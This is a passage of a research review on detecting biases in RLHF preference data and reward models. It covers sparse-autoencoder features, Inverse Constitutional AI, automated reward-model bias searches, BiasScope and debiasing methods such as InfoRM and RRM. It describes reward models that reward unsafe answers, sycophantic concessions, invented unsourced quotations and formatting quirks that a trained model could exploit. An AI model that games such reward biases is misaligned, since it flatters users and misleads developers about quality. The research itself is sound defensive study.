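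The sustainability result shows both a strength of the method and a limitation. Annotators seem to have disliked the responses that mentioned sustainability because they were irrelevant. Someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Someone else wanted help building a first website and got advice on hosting companies that use renewable energy. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about it. Whether the feature counts as a bias therefore depends on the prompt, but the autoencoder takes only the responses as input.

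Movva and colleagues left the prompt out because including it barely improved predictions of preferences. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a model rates A as more likely to win in a pair that A won than in a pair that B won. Guessing would score 0.5. Embeddings of the responses alone averaged 0.717, and the best way of adding the prompt raised the average to 0.726. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, where AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The prompt can still matter for finding biases, because a feature can predict the labels well while its description omits the condition that makes it objectionable, as in the sustainability example.

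Preferences also differ between datasets. Each autoencoder learns its own features, so to compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5-mini mark them on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasises harms did well on Reddit and badly on Community Alignment. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while on PRISM it had the most negative effect of the 12 features. The prompts also differ between datasets, so the annotators do not necessarily have opposite tastes. Either way, a developer who mixes the datasets, as many do, trains the reward model on conflicting labels.

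Annotators of the same dataset can disagree just as much. Prose instead of lists is the least popular feature in Community Alignment, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer it.

### How much of the preference the features capture

The first check was whether the features predict the labels. A regression on all 32 features reached an AUC of 0.672, averaged over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features capture about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, which is a large share given that only about four features are active per pair.

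The average hides large differences between datasets. On LMArena the features did almost as well as the reward model (0.700 against 0.716), but on HH-RLHF they did much worse (0.587 against 0.789). Most of the HH-RLHF shortfall comes from the embeddings, which reach only 0.647 even when used in full. The autoencoder can't recover a bias that the embeddings don't capture, however many features it has. The list of biases for LMArena may therefore be fairly complete for large effects, but the one for HH-RLHF probably isn't.

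Movva and colleagues then compared the features with annotators' own explanations, which exist for part of Community Alignment. GPT-5 judged whether any of a pair's four active features matched what the annotator had written. It found a match for 60.4% of 5,000 explanations, against 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The gap is good evidence that the active features capture what annotators noticed. But the high rate for random features suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to fit almost any explanation. GPT-5 also had instructions to ignore direction, so it could count a match when an annotator liked a feature that usually lowers the win rate.

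Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated the 47 strongest features on five datasets. By majority, they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. The ratings show that the descriptions are clear and interesting, but the raters didn't check whether the descriptions were true.

Finally, Movva and colleagues reran the method on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and with a different random starting point, and paired each feature with its nearest equivalent in the other run. Most of the pairs they give as examples are close, such as a pair in which both features are about refusing to provide harmful content. But every feature has a nearest neighbour, even if the match is poor, so examples are weaker evidence than a count of good matches would be.

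### Relabelling the LMArena pairs

Once the autoencoder has processed a dataset, every pair has a value for every feature. These values can serve as bias labels, without anyone having to think of the bias first or run a judge model on the whole dataset.

Movva and colleagues used this to correct the LMArena data. They ranked the pairs by the refusal feature, took up to 1,000 with the strongest values and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. On the safety questions, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 pairs swapped. On the other questions, including maths and following instructions, accuracy stayed within the original model's margin of error.

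The original figure of 8.9% means that the reward model had learned to prefer unsafe answers quite consistently, and correcting 1,000 pairs undid much of that. When Movva and colleagues used the same swaps to recompute the LMArena ratings of 30 chatbots, 16 moved by 50 points or more, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This is the most practical result in favour of discovery, but it covers only one feature in one dataset. The feature was also easy to judge, since few developers want a reward model that favours toxic content. Swapping labels teaches the opposite preference, which suits safety but not a feature such as lists. Refusals are also a familiar category that a judge model can label directly. For a separate check, Movva and colleagues had a judge model find explicit refusals in LMArena, and it flagged 8.8% of the pairs. The label-swapping experiment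 doesn't show whether relabelling those pairs would have worked just as well.

### Asking a language model for principles

An older method dispenses with embeddings as the source of features and has a language model guess why each response won. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, named it after constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. They work backwards from the feedback to the list. Formally, they look for the constitution c that

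maximises agreement(original labels, labels from a language model that follows c), with at most n principles in c

Their algorithm approximates this in five steps:

1. Show a language model one preference pair and its label, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat for many pairs.
2. Group similar principles by clustering their embeddings.
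3. Pick one principle at random from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each principle to the pairs and vote for the first response, the second or "not relevant". Compare the votes with the labels.
5. Drop principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top n.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, performance fell on every dataset they tried, so a language model's guesses about why people chose a response aren't reliable until someone tests them against the labels.

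Findeis and colleagues also tested the method on data with known rules. They built small datasets from three rules each, such as "prefer cats over dogs", and the resulting constitutions often came close to the original rules. In a harder test, they reversed all the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences. GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one derived from 65 reversed pairs. With the original labels, a constitution made almost no difference, because GPT-4o's choices already matched most of them. A high score on ordinary preference data may therefore reflect the language model's existing preferences more than the principles.

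To look for biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. For each principle listed, the table shows how often the response it favoured had won and, in brackets, the share of pairs it applied to.

| Select the response that... | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% (97%) | 57.7% (97%) |
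| uses a numbered list | 62.3% (46%) | 71.6% (18%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (10%) | 26.1% (23%) |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 40.8% (10%) | 58.0% (46%) |

The last row shows another reversal between datasets, found in a completely different way. The row on vagueness shows that annotators clearly disliked vague answers, so neither method would reveal the bias towards vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models.

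Like Movva and colleagues, Findeis and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations. They add that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, so an annotator may not have had any of the listed principles in mind.

### Which method finds more

Movva and colleagues compared the autoencoder with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. For each dataset, they put a method's top ten features in one regression, controlled for length, and counted how many significantly predicted the labels. The totals were 43 of 50 for the autoencoder and 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both methods' features were in the same regression, the totals were 34 and 21. Their claim that the autoencoder finds more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences is based on these counts.

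The autoencoder's advantage is probably real, but the count exaggerates how much it matters. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find principles about length, which are unlikely to be significant in a regression that already controls for length. The autoencoder also had no lead on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the two methods tied at 8 when tested separately and Inverse Constitutional AI led by 8 to 4 in the joint regression. Movva and colleagues also acknowledge that a significant feature isn't necessarily useful.

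The language model's top ten principles for LMArena included nothing about unsafe content or Markdown formatting, two of the largest effects in the data. One of them, "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", is too general to act on. The autoencoder's features were more specific, probably because it never sees which response won, so nothing in its training favours respectable features. A language model that is shown the winner can always produce a respectable reason for the choice.

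The number of principles kept also matters. When Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidates and searched them by hand, they did find a preference for numbered lists on LMArena, so some of what the method misses in its top ten may be further down the list. Since 21 principles remained significant alongside the autoencoder's features, a developer who can run both methods would learn something from each.

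### Later tools

The most direct successor to Inverse Constitutional AI is a toolkit that Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, released for measuring traits such as verbosity or confidence. A judge model marks which response in each pair shows a trait more, and the toolkit compares these marks with people's choices:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one response over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and in this set-up it equals twice the rate of agreement minus 1. On 10,000 LMArena conversations, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, both higher than factual correctness at 0.11. Refusing to answer had a strength of −0.05.

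That is compatible with the −31 points that Movva and colleagues found for refusals. A change in win rate is on the same scale as κ, and multiplying −0.31 by the 16% of pairs in which the feature occurs gives −0.05. The match is partly luck, since the two analyses used different samples and only one held length fixed. Still, the comparison shows that the ranking of biases depends on the measure. Refusals have a large effect in a small share of pairs, so a developer who sorted traits by strength could easily overlook them.

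The toolkit can discover new traits with Inverse Constitutional AI, but Findeis and colleagues mostly used a list they had written by hand, so that they could compare results across datasets and models. They based the list partly on traits that automatic methods had found earlier. Discovering biases and listing them in advance are less opposed in practice than in theory, because biases that are discovered repeatedly end up on the next list.

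One of their comparisons, between two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, suggests what such traits look like in excess. Meta had an experimental version on LMArena that differed from the one it released to the public. The LMArena version was almost always more verbose (a strength of 0.97) and almost always used more bold and italics (0.96). LMArena users reward longer and more structured answers, though the comparison can't show that Meta tuned the model for this preference.

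Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that a list of principles doesn't specify what to do when two of them conflict. They applied the same principles in two ways, by letting a language model decide how to weigh them and by taking a simple majority vote over them. The two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Different language models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of the same model.

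Rewriting the weaker principles in light of counterexamples raised the agreement between the two procedures to 78%, but raised the accuracy of the language model's reconstructed labels only from 64.5% to 65.5%. This also affects the autoencoder approach, because it uses one language model to write the descriptions and another to check them. A developer who uses a discovered description to label new pairs may get noticeably different labels from different judge models. Using the autoencoder's own values avoids this, at least for data similar to its training data.

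*SparseRM* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders, but builds their features into the preference model itself, which is closer to searching the reward model than the data. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) returns to asking a language model for reasons, but doesn't show it which option won. Instead, the model gives reasons for choosing each option in a pair. Language models then condense the reasons into a small set of named dimensions, and a judge model compares options on each one. Finally, a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that matches each dimension.

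Fifteen dimensions found by the method accounted for only 6% of the variation between chatbot responses, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The dimensions may still capture what annotators care about, since much of the remaining variation may not affect anyone's choice. But the method improved predictions of people's choices in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, and we don't yet know whether it would do the same for chatbot responses.

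## The case for searching the reward model itself

The preference data affect the language model only through the reward model's scores, so a pattern in the data does harm only if the reward model has learned it. The reward model can also have harmful quirks that don't appear in the labels.

Reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found, and they can also keep preferences from the language models they started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared 10 leading open reward models and found significant differences along several dimensions of human value, which they trace to the underlying pretrained models. Two developers who start from different pretrained models could therefore train on the same flawless labels and still end up with reward models that favour different values.

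A search of the data is also limited to what the pairs contain. Very few pairs would differ in the number of spaces between words, for example, so the labels provide almost no evidence about spacing. The reward model still scores badly spaced text, and anyone with access to the model can find that score by writing such text and running the model on it.

A search of the model can also miss things that a search of the data finds. It covers only the prompts that someone supplies, whereas a dataset already contains prompts. It can't show which pairs gave the model a bias, which Movva and colleagues needed to know to repair the LMArena data. And a developer can search the data before training any model.

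People can search a reward model for biases by hand. While testing five reward models for familiar biases, Fein and colleagues came across a new one, towards the styles of particular language models. But it takes a person time to think of each guess and test it, so recent work uses language models to do both.

### An evolutionary search

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, treat the problem as a search over attributes. An attribute A is a description in words, such as "ends with 'Hope this helps!'", together with a yes-or-no classifier that decides whether a response fits it. To measure how much the reward model favours A, they use counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ as nearly as possible only in A:

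strength(A) = average of [r(x, version with A) − r(x, version without A)]

One could instead compare ordinary responses that happen to have the attribute with ones that don't. Wang and colleagues decided against this because responses with a rare attribute are hard to collect.

A high strength alone doesn't make an attribute a bias, since the reward model ought to favour accuracy. So a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also compares the two versions. The search looks for attributes with a high strength and a low win rate with the judge:

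1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, write responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that set the high-scoring ones apart. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing them, so that the language model looks for faults in what are really the favourites.
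3. A language model rewrites responses to add each attribute, with instructions to change as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both versions. The algorithm drops up to 40% of the attributes, starting with those the reward model favours least.
5. The judge compares the versions for the remaining attributes, and the algorithm drops up to 30% of these, starting with those the judge likes best.
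6. The algorithm keeps the attributes on or near the Pareto frontier. An attribute is on the frontier if no other attribute is both more rewarded and more disliked.
7. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, using the results so far, and the process returns to step 3.

A full run starts with 64 attributes, keeps 16 after each of the first four rounds and ends with at most 10. It tests 320 attributes in all.

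Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, one of the strongest open reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the Llama-based 8B version averages 84.1% on RewardBench 2, up from 73.1% for its predecessor. For prompts, Wang's team listed 20 topics, including Python debugging, workplace emails, dream interpretation and conspiracy theories, and had a language model generate questions on each.

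They then retested the finalists on separate prompts, using three models to do the rewriting. An attribute passed only if at least two of the three sets of rewrites supported it, after a correction for the number of attributes tested. The runs produced 17 finalists from seven of the topics, and 10 passed on both counts. The table shows some that passed and some that did not, with the range across the three rewriting models.

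| Attribute | Topic | Gain in reward score | Judge prefers the version with it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | political opinions | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% | yes |
| Quotation from an official, with no citation | made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% | yes |
| Claims to learn continuously from interactions | AI consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% | yes |
| Suggests seeing a mental health professional if distressed | conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% | yes |
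| Describes mistakes that get people caught | unethical behaviour | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21–57% | yes |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.9 to +1.0 | 50% | no |
| Long bullet points instead of short, punchy lines | TikTok ideas | +0.3 to +6.4 | 18–33% | no |

The row on TikTok ideas shows why one rewriting model isn't enough. Long bullet points appeared to add 6.4 to the score when one model did the rewriting, but 0.3 and 1.0 when the other two did. The first model had presumably changed something else as well.

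The second row is the most worrying. In one test, a user asked whether a newspaper had published a correction, and the original response said it couldn't provide that information. The rewritten version added a quoted denial from an invented editor-in-chief. On average, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with such quotations.

Triple spacing is the strangest result and the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't change the words. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 1.2 predicts that the triple-spaced version will be preferred 77% of the time, but the judge chose it 2% of the time. The bias also depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested all 20 topics, triple spacing clearly raised the score on 11 and clearly lowered it on seven, with effects ranging from +2.4 for conspiracy theories to −3.7 for workplace emails. The average effect over the 20 topics is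 less than 0.1, so a search that pooled them would probably have missed the bias.

Some of the other gains are harder to attribute. In many of the published examples, the original response is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about mental health makes that response several times longer and less curt, even though the rewriting models were told to keep the length about the same. Part of the gain of 2.5 to 3.2 may therefore come from the change in length and tone rather than the mention of mental health.

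It is also uncertain how much damage these biases would do in training. Wang and colleagues concede that a language model may never learn some of them, because it would hardly ever produce such text. Shapira and colleagues' analysis of optimisation supports this. None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, and fewer than 2% had an unsourced quotation. This weakens the argument for searching the reward model, at least for the oddest findings. Wang and colleagues reply that it is hard to predict which behaviours will arise during optimisation, so a developer is better off knowing about the biases.

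### Evolution against a flat search

Refining attributes over several rounds complicates the search, so Wang and colleagues tested whether it helps. They compared three searches, each limited to 320 attributes: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round that tests all 320 at once and keeps the best. They scored each search by adding up the strengths of the attributes it found, giving less credit to any attribute that resembled an earlier one.

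Five rounds did best, three rounds came second and the flat search came last. But each configuration ran only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced any attributes that passed the final filter. Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

The discovery of triple spacing also indirectly supports refinement. The language model that proposes attributes works from sampled responses, but none of the responses that Wang and colleagues checked had triple spaces, so the search most likely found this attribute by varying an earlier one.

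To see what the first step can miss, they also planted biases. They used copies of one reward model for both roles. When a response had a chosen attribute (an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, or lists), they raised its score in one copy and lowered it by the same amount in the copy that acted as judge. They then added random noise to the scores to represent everything else that affects them.

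The language model could still propose the right attribute when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. Detection depended more on how common the attribute was among the responses. It worked best when many responses had the attribute and many didn't, and it got worse as the attribute became very rare or very common. So the first step of the model search, like the data search, needs the attribute to vary in the text at hand. The model search can get around this limitation through refinement, which can create text that nobody has sampled.

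### Mining the mistakes of judge models

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to judge models. Its search starts from a judge's errors and has the judge explain them. A reward model can't explain its errors because it outputs only a number.

BiasScope starts from a library of seven known biases and a set of preference pairs, which Lai and colleagues took from RewardBench. A second language model, called the teacher, rewrites each rejected response to show a bias drawn at random from the library. The judge then compares the chosen response with the altered one and explains its decision. When it picks the wrong response, it has to explain its faulty reasoning further, which tends to reveal more of what misled it. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases behind them and merges duplicates.

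Each new candidate must then pass a test on JudgeBench, a set of about 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The teacher rewrites every wrong answer so that it shows the candidate bias. If the judge makes more errors than before, the candidate joins the library, and the next round starts from the larger library. One bias found this way was a tendency to overrate new or unusual information.

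Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on each of seven open models, with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, and found between 14 and 48 biases per model. Later rounds found fewer new ones. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the count fell with model size, from 48 for the 1.5B model to 19 for the 14B one. Averaged over the validated biases, the judges' error rate on JudgeBench rose by 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Error rates rose most in maths, where the judges had been most accurate, by an average of 11.1 points.

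The average effect is too large to be chance, but the number of biases is less certain. A candidate passed if it raised the error rate by any amount, so some of the 48 probably have no real effect. The total also depends on the amount of data. In a single round on another dataset, the count for Mistral-7B rose from 12 with a quarter of the pairs to 27 with all of them. The slowdown after four rounds therefore shows only that the procedure is running out of new biases to find on those particular pairs, and the judge may have others.

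The rewriting may also explain some of the errors. A wrong answer could become more convincing because the teacher accidentally corrected it, or because it got longer. Accidental corrections were rare. By GPT-OSS-120B's labels, the rejected response gave the same answer as the chosen one in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones.

Length is harder to rule out. On RewardBench, the rewritten responses raised the error rates of two judges by about 21 points on average. When Lai and colleagues cut those responses off at roughly the original length, the rise was 2.2 points. They conclude that length isn't the main cause, which seems too strong, since most of the effect disappeared along with the extra length. But cutting a response off also damages it. Responses padded only for length and then cut off led to fewer errors than the originals, so the 2.2 points probably understate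 the effect of the other biases.

Lai and colleagues also had the teacher add the discovered biases to the rejected responses in UltraFeedback. They then trained two of the judges on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives error rates on RewardBench.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
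|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Trained on the original UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback with added biases | 13.3% | 20.3% |

Training on the altered pairs clearly beat training on the original ones, but mostly because the original ones made the judges worse. Compared with no training, the gain is about one point. Errors on the safety questions rose for both models, from 13.6% to 20.2% for Mistral and from 13.5% to 15.4% for Llama. Lai and colleagues also didn't test pairs built from only the seven biases they started with, so the discovered biases may have contributed little to the improvement.

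The discovered biases seem to carry over between models. Lai and colleagues took ten biases found in the smallest judge, used them to rewrite JudgeBench, and kept the 1,178 pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both orders and that passed a manual check. On the resulting test, JudgeBench-Pro, four of five strong models did about as well as guessing or worse, and GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. Selecting pairs that one model had already misjudged was bound to make the test hard for others. Still, a developer may be able to learn something about an expensive model's biases without running the whole search on it.

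### Reading the features inside

Both of these searches use only the model's outputs. One can also examine the reward model's internals by applying a sparse autoencoder to a hidden state, the same method that Movva and colleagues applied to pairs of responses.

The list example at the start assumed, for simplicity, that the score was a weighted sum of features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM for which this is true. They first train an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model, using the last token of each of 50 million text sequences. For the larger of their two base models, this yields about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active at once. They then discard the layers above the middle one, attach the autoencoder's encoder, and compute the score as

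r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where z_i is the value of feature i and w_i its weight. Training on 80,000 Skywork preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss sets the weights and adjusts the layers below, while the encoder stays fixed. Afterwards, GPT-4o describes each feature from the passages that activate it.

In principle, this lets a developer audit the model simply by looking for features that ought not to matter, reading their weights and changing them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues illustrate the design with features for compliments, profanity and attempts to bypass restrictions. The weight on compliments is an obvious place to look for a bias towards flattery. To test whether the weights gave them control, they rescaled the weight of one safety feature, which raised the scores of safe answers to risky requests and hardly changed other scores.

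The readable features didn't make the reward model less accurate. The best version of SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a larger conventional model in the Skywork series. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4%.

They didn't use SARM to discover a bias, however. All the features they present in detail have the sign one would want, such as a positive weight for ethical considerations and a negative one for harmful advice. But one of the three example passages for the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Through this feature, the reward model may partly be rewarding polite endings, much as Skywork-V2-8B rewarded "Hope this helps!". A developer who read only GPT-4o's description of the feature would miss this.

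*SAFER* (2025) also looks for safety features, but in an existing reward model instead of a new one. Riggs and Brinkmann did find unwanted features in an earlier study of this kind, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained autoencoders on six layers of an open 7B preference model (another name for a reward model), with about 32,000 features per layer. The model had been trained on HH-RLHF, and they examined the 2,000 pairs whose two scores differed most. To find which features mattered, they estimated every feature's effect on the score with an approximation that takes little compute, then switched off the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the change.

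Several of the features they found were plainly undesirable. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. On each of four factual questions, the score also rose when the assistant said it had been wrong and the user was right. Li and colleagues had planted a similar phrase to imitate sycophancy, but this reward model had learned to reward it from ordinary data. Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the score.

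A reader of the study counted some of these strings in the training data. Among pairs where only one response had a web address, that response won 17% of the time, so a search of the data could have found this pattern too. Responses with "I don't know" won 42% of such pairs, which by itself would justify a penalty of only about 0.3. In one example, switching off the "I don't know" feature raised a response's score by 1.2. This suggests the model penalized the phrase more than the data supported, although the example comes from the cases with the largest effects.

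The features explained only part of what Riggs and Brinkmann saw. Switching off the three features linked to conceding an error lowered the inflated scores, but not to what they would have been without the concession. Other features, which responded to famous names and film titles, could not be used to change the score. The model was also weak, and Riggs expected a better one to have fewer such quirks.

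Another reader asked whether the autoencoders were necessary, since someone could notice that many high-scoring responses contain thanks, then add thanks to another response and see whether its score goes up. Riggs replied that the features also isolate an effect, because an edit meant to change one thing often changes several. He was less optimistic about using them to find biases without a starting hypothesis. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raise the reward, and report that these first attempts were less fruitful than having a language model propose attributes.

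### What the search can't propose or condemn

The main objection to the automated searches is that they can find only biases that one language model proposes and another rates as undesirable. If so, the list of biases just comes from a language model instead of a researcher.

In BiasScope, the number of biases found depended heavily on the teacher, the model that proposes them. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, one teacher found 29 biases, another 19 and a third only 9. Lai and colleagues take the higher counts for stronger teachers as a sign that the biases are real. They may be right, but the counts also mean that a weak teacher leaves many biases undiscovered.

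The reply is that the proposing model has help finding biases. It works from responses that the reward model has scored or mistakes that the judge has explained, and it can build on attributes that have already tested well. Few researchers would have guessed that triple spaces help with questions about politicians and hurt in workplace emails. Wang and colleagues also take their experiment with planted biases as evidence that the search hasn't missed anything obvious and pervasive. However, the planted biases involved "Sure", headings and lists, which are among the first attributes anyone would suspect, so the experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Thirteen of the 20 topics produced no finalists, and it is unclear whether the reward model has no serious biases on those topics or the search failed to find them.

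*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model as its own adversary to find failures, without first proposing them in words.

The judge is the more serious limitation. If it shares a bias with the reward model, its win rate for the biased attribute will be high and the search will discard that attribute. BiasScope shows how easily judge models can be misled. The judge may also reject attributes that a developer would keep. Claude judged against the suggestion to see a mental health professional in about four out of five cases, but some developers would want a chatbot to say this to a distressed person who believes a conspiracy theory.

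Another problem with requiring the judge to disapprove is that it rules out some real biases. "Hope this helps!" reliably raised the reward score by about 0.9, and it failed only because the judge was indifferent. The judge was right to be indifferent to a phrase with no content, so a reward model that predicts a 71% preference for it is biased. Three of the seven finalists that failed did so because the judge was indifferent. A developer looking for features that shouldn't matter could keep such attributes by testing how far the reward model departs from the judge, instead of requiring the judge to object.

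Other designs depend less on a judge's taste. BiasScope validates its candidates on questions with objectively correct answers, so a rise in errors is bad regardless of style. This works for maths and code, but not for tasks without a correct answer, such as writing a condolence letter. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a candidate only if the reward model disagrees with a human preference and a counterfactual test confirms the effect, so people again decide what counts as a mistake.

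## The case for training without naming any bias

Searching the preference data or the reward model produces a list of biases that a developer still has to check and remove. Label-free debiasing doesn't need this list. If the training method itself makes a reward model rely less on shortcuts (features that predict the preference label but aren't what the developer wants), nobody has to label or describe them.

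In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) doubt, as Movva and colleagues do, that a developer can list every shortcut, because some aren't observable. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) note in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that established methods for classifiers also need labels for each training example's spurious attributes, which are hard to obtain for preference data. Their own method still needs a list, because it penalises shortcuts that the developer chooses, such as length or tone.

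Shortcuts and real preferences both predict the labels, so predictive accuracy can't distinguish them. Each method below relies instead on an assumption about how shortcuts behave.

### Compressing the representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, assume that a reward model goes wrong because it holds on to too much detail about each response. They insert a compressed representation S between the language model and the score, and aim to

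maximise I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Here I is mutual information, X is the text of the prompt and responses, and Y records which response won. The first term is the information S carries about the preference. The second term is the information S carries about the text beyond that, and β sets how heavily this second term is penalised. Unlike DIR's objective, this one contains no bias label.

As with DIR, training replaces both terms with bounds that a network can compute:

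1. The network turns each response into a mean and a variance for every coordinate of S.
2. It draws the coordinates at random from normal distributions with those means and variances.
3. A small second network turns S into a score, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the scores of the two responses.
4. A penalty measures how far each response's distributions are from a standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1.

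The quantity to minimise is

Bradley-Terry loss + β · [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

where KL is the divergence from the standard normal. A coordinate that has mean 0 and variance 1 for every response costs nothing and reveals nothing. If its mean is 2 and its standard deviation 0.5 for some response, the penalty is about 2.3. The network therefore gains from using a coordinate only if this lowers the preference loss by more than β times the penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a later paper on InfoRM, keeps the same objective.

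This removes details that don't help predict the labels, but a bias in the labels does help. If annotators chose the list in 67% of otherwise equal pairs, then knowing which answer is a list lowers the loss. A large β might still remove a weak bias while leaving stronger signals of quality. It might also remove the signals of quality and leave the bias, because recording in S whether an answer is a list takes far less information than recording whether its argument is sound.

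Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation, with a large reward model standing in for the human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, using both the original labels and a version with 25% of them deliberately made wrong. When they trained a language model against an ordinary small reward model, the large model's score eventually fell while the small model's kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout. This is good evidence of stability, but the wrong labels were noise, so the simulation doesn't show that InfoRM removes a bias.

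The InfoRM experiments also included reward models trained on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 comparing the resulting chatbots. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM chatbot beat one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty in 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5%. Its lead was smaller on prompts from another dataset (38.5% to 26.3%), where it roughly matched WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models (30.3% to 29.2%). Since length and formatting also affect GPT-4's judgments, these results don't show which biases shrank, if any.

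### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues based Robust Reward Model training (RRM) on the assumption that a shortcut doesn't depend on the prompt. An answer moved to the wrong prompt keeps its formatting and length but loses most of its value, since an answer about tax law, for example, is good only if someone asked about tax law.

For each preference pair, the method takes two other pairs at random, which gives six responses for one prompt: two on topic and four off topic. These six can form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. Simple rules label the other 14:

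- In the eight pairs with one on-topic response, that response wins.
- In the six pairs with two off-topic responses, the result is a tie, so the right prediction is 50%.

The on-topic winners and off-topic losers come from the same pool of responses, so lists are about equally common in both. The ties reduce a preference for lists more directly. Suppose the score is a sum of features, as in the earlier example, and lists are compared with prose equally often in the original pairs and the ties. One weight has to fit a 67% preference for lists in the original pair and 50% in each of the six ties. The average is about 52%, so the best weight falls from 0.7 to 0.1. It doesn't reach zero because the original pairs are still in the data.

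A real network has more freedom than this, and could learn to ignore lists when both answers are off topic but still favour them when both are on topic. Liu and colleagues claim that their extra pairs remove any causal effect of the artifact on the label. This holds only under their assumptions about how the labels arise, and the extra pairs can't change how annotators labelled the original ones.

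The full set of new pairs would also be very large, and most would be too easy for the reward model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 preference pairs, then ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which left 2.4 million training pairs in all. A tie passes this filter only if the first model gave one of the off-topic answers at least a 70% chance of winning. A 67% preference for lists would not be enough on its own, but it could be enough in combination with another shortcut.

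There is some theory behind keeping the ties that the model gets most wrong. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study ties between responses of equal quality that differ in a spurious feature. In a simplified linear model, the strength with which such a tie corrects the model is proportional to

tanh(m/2)

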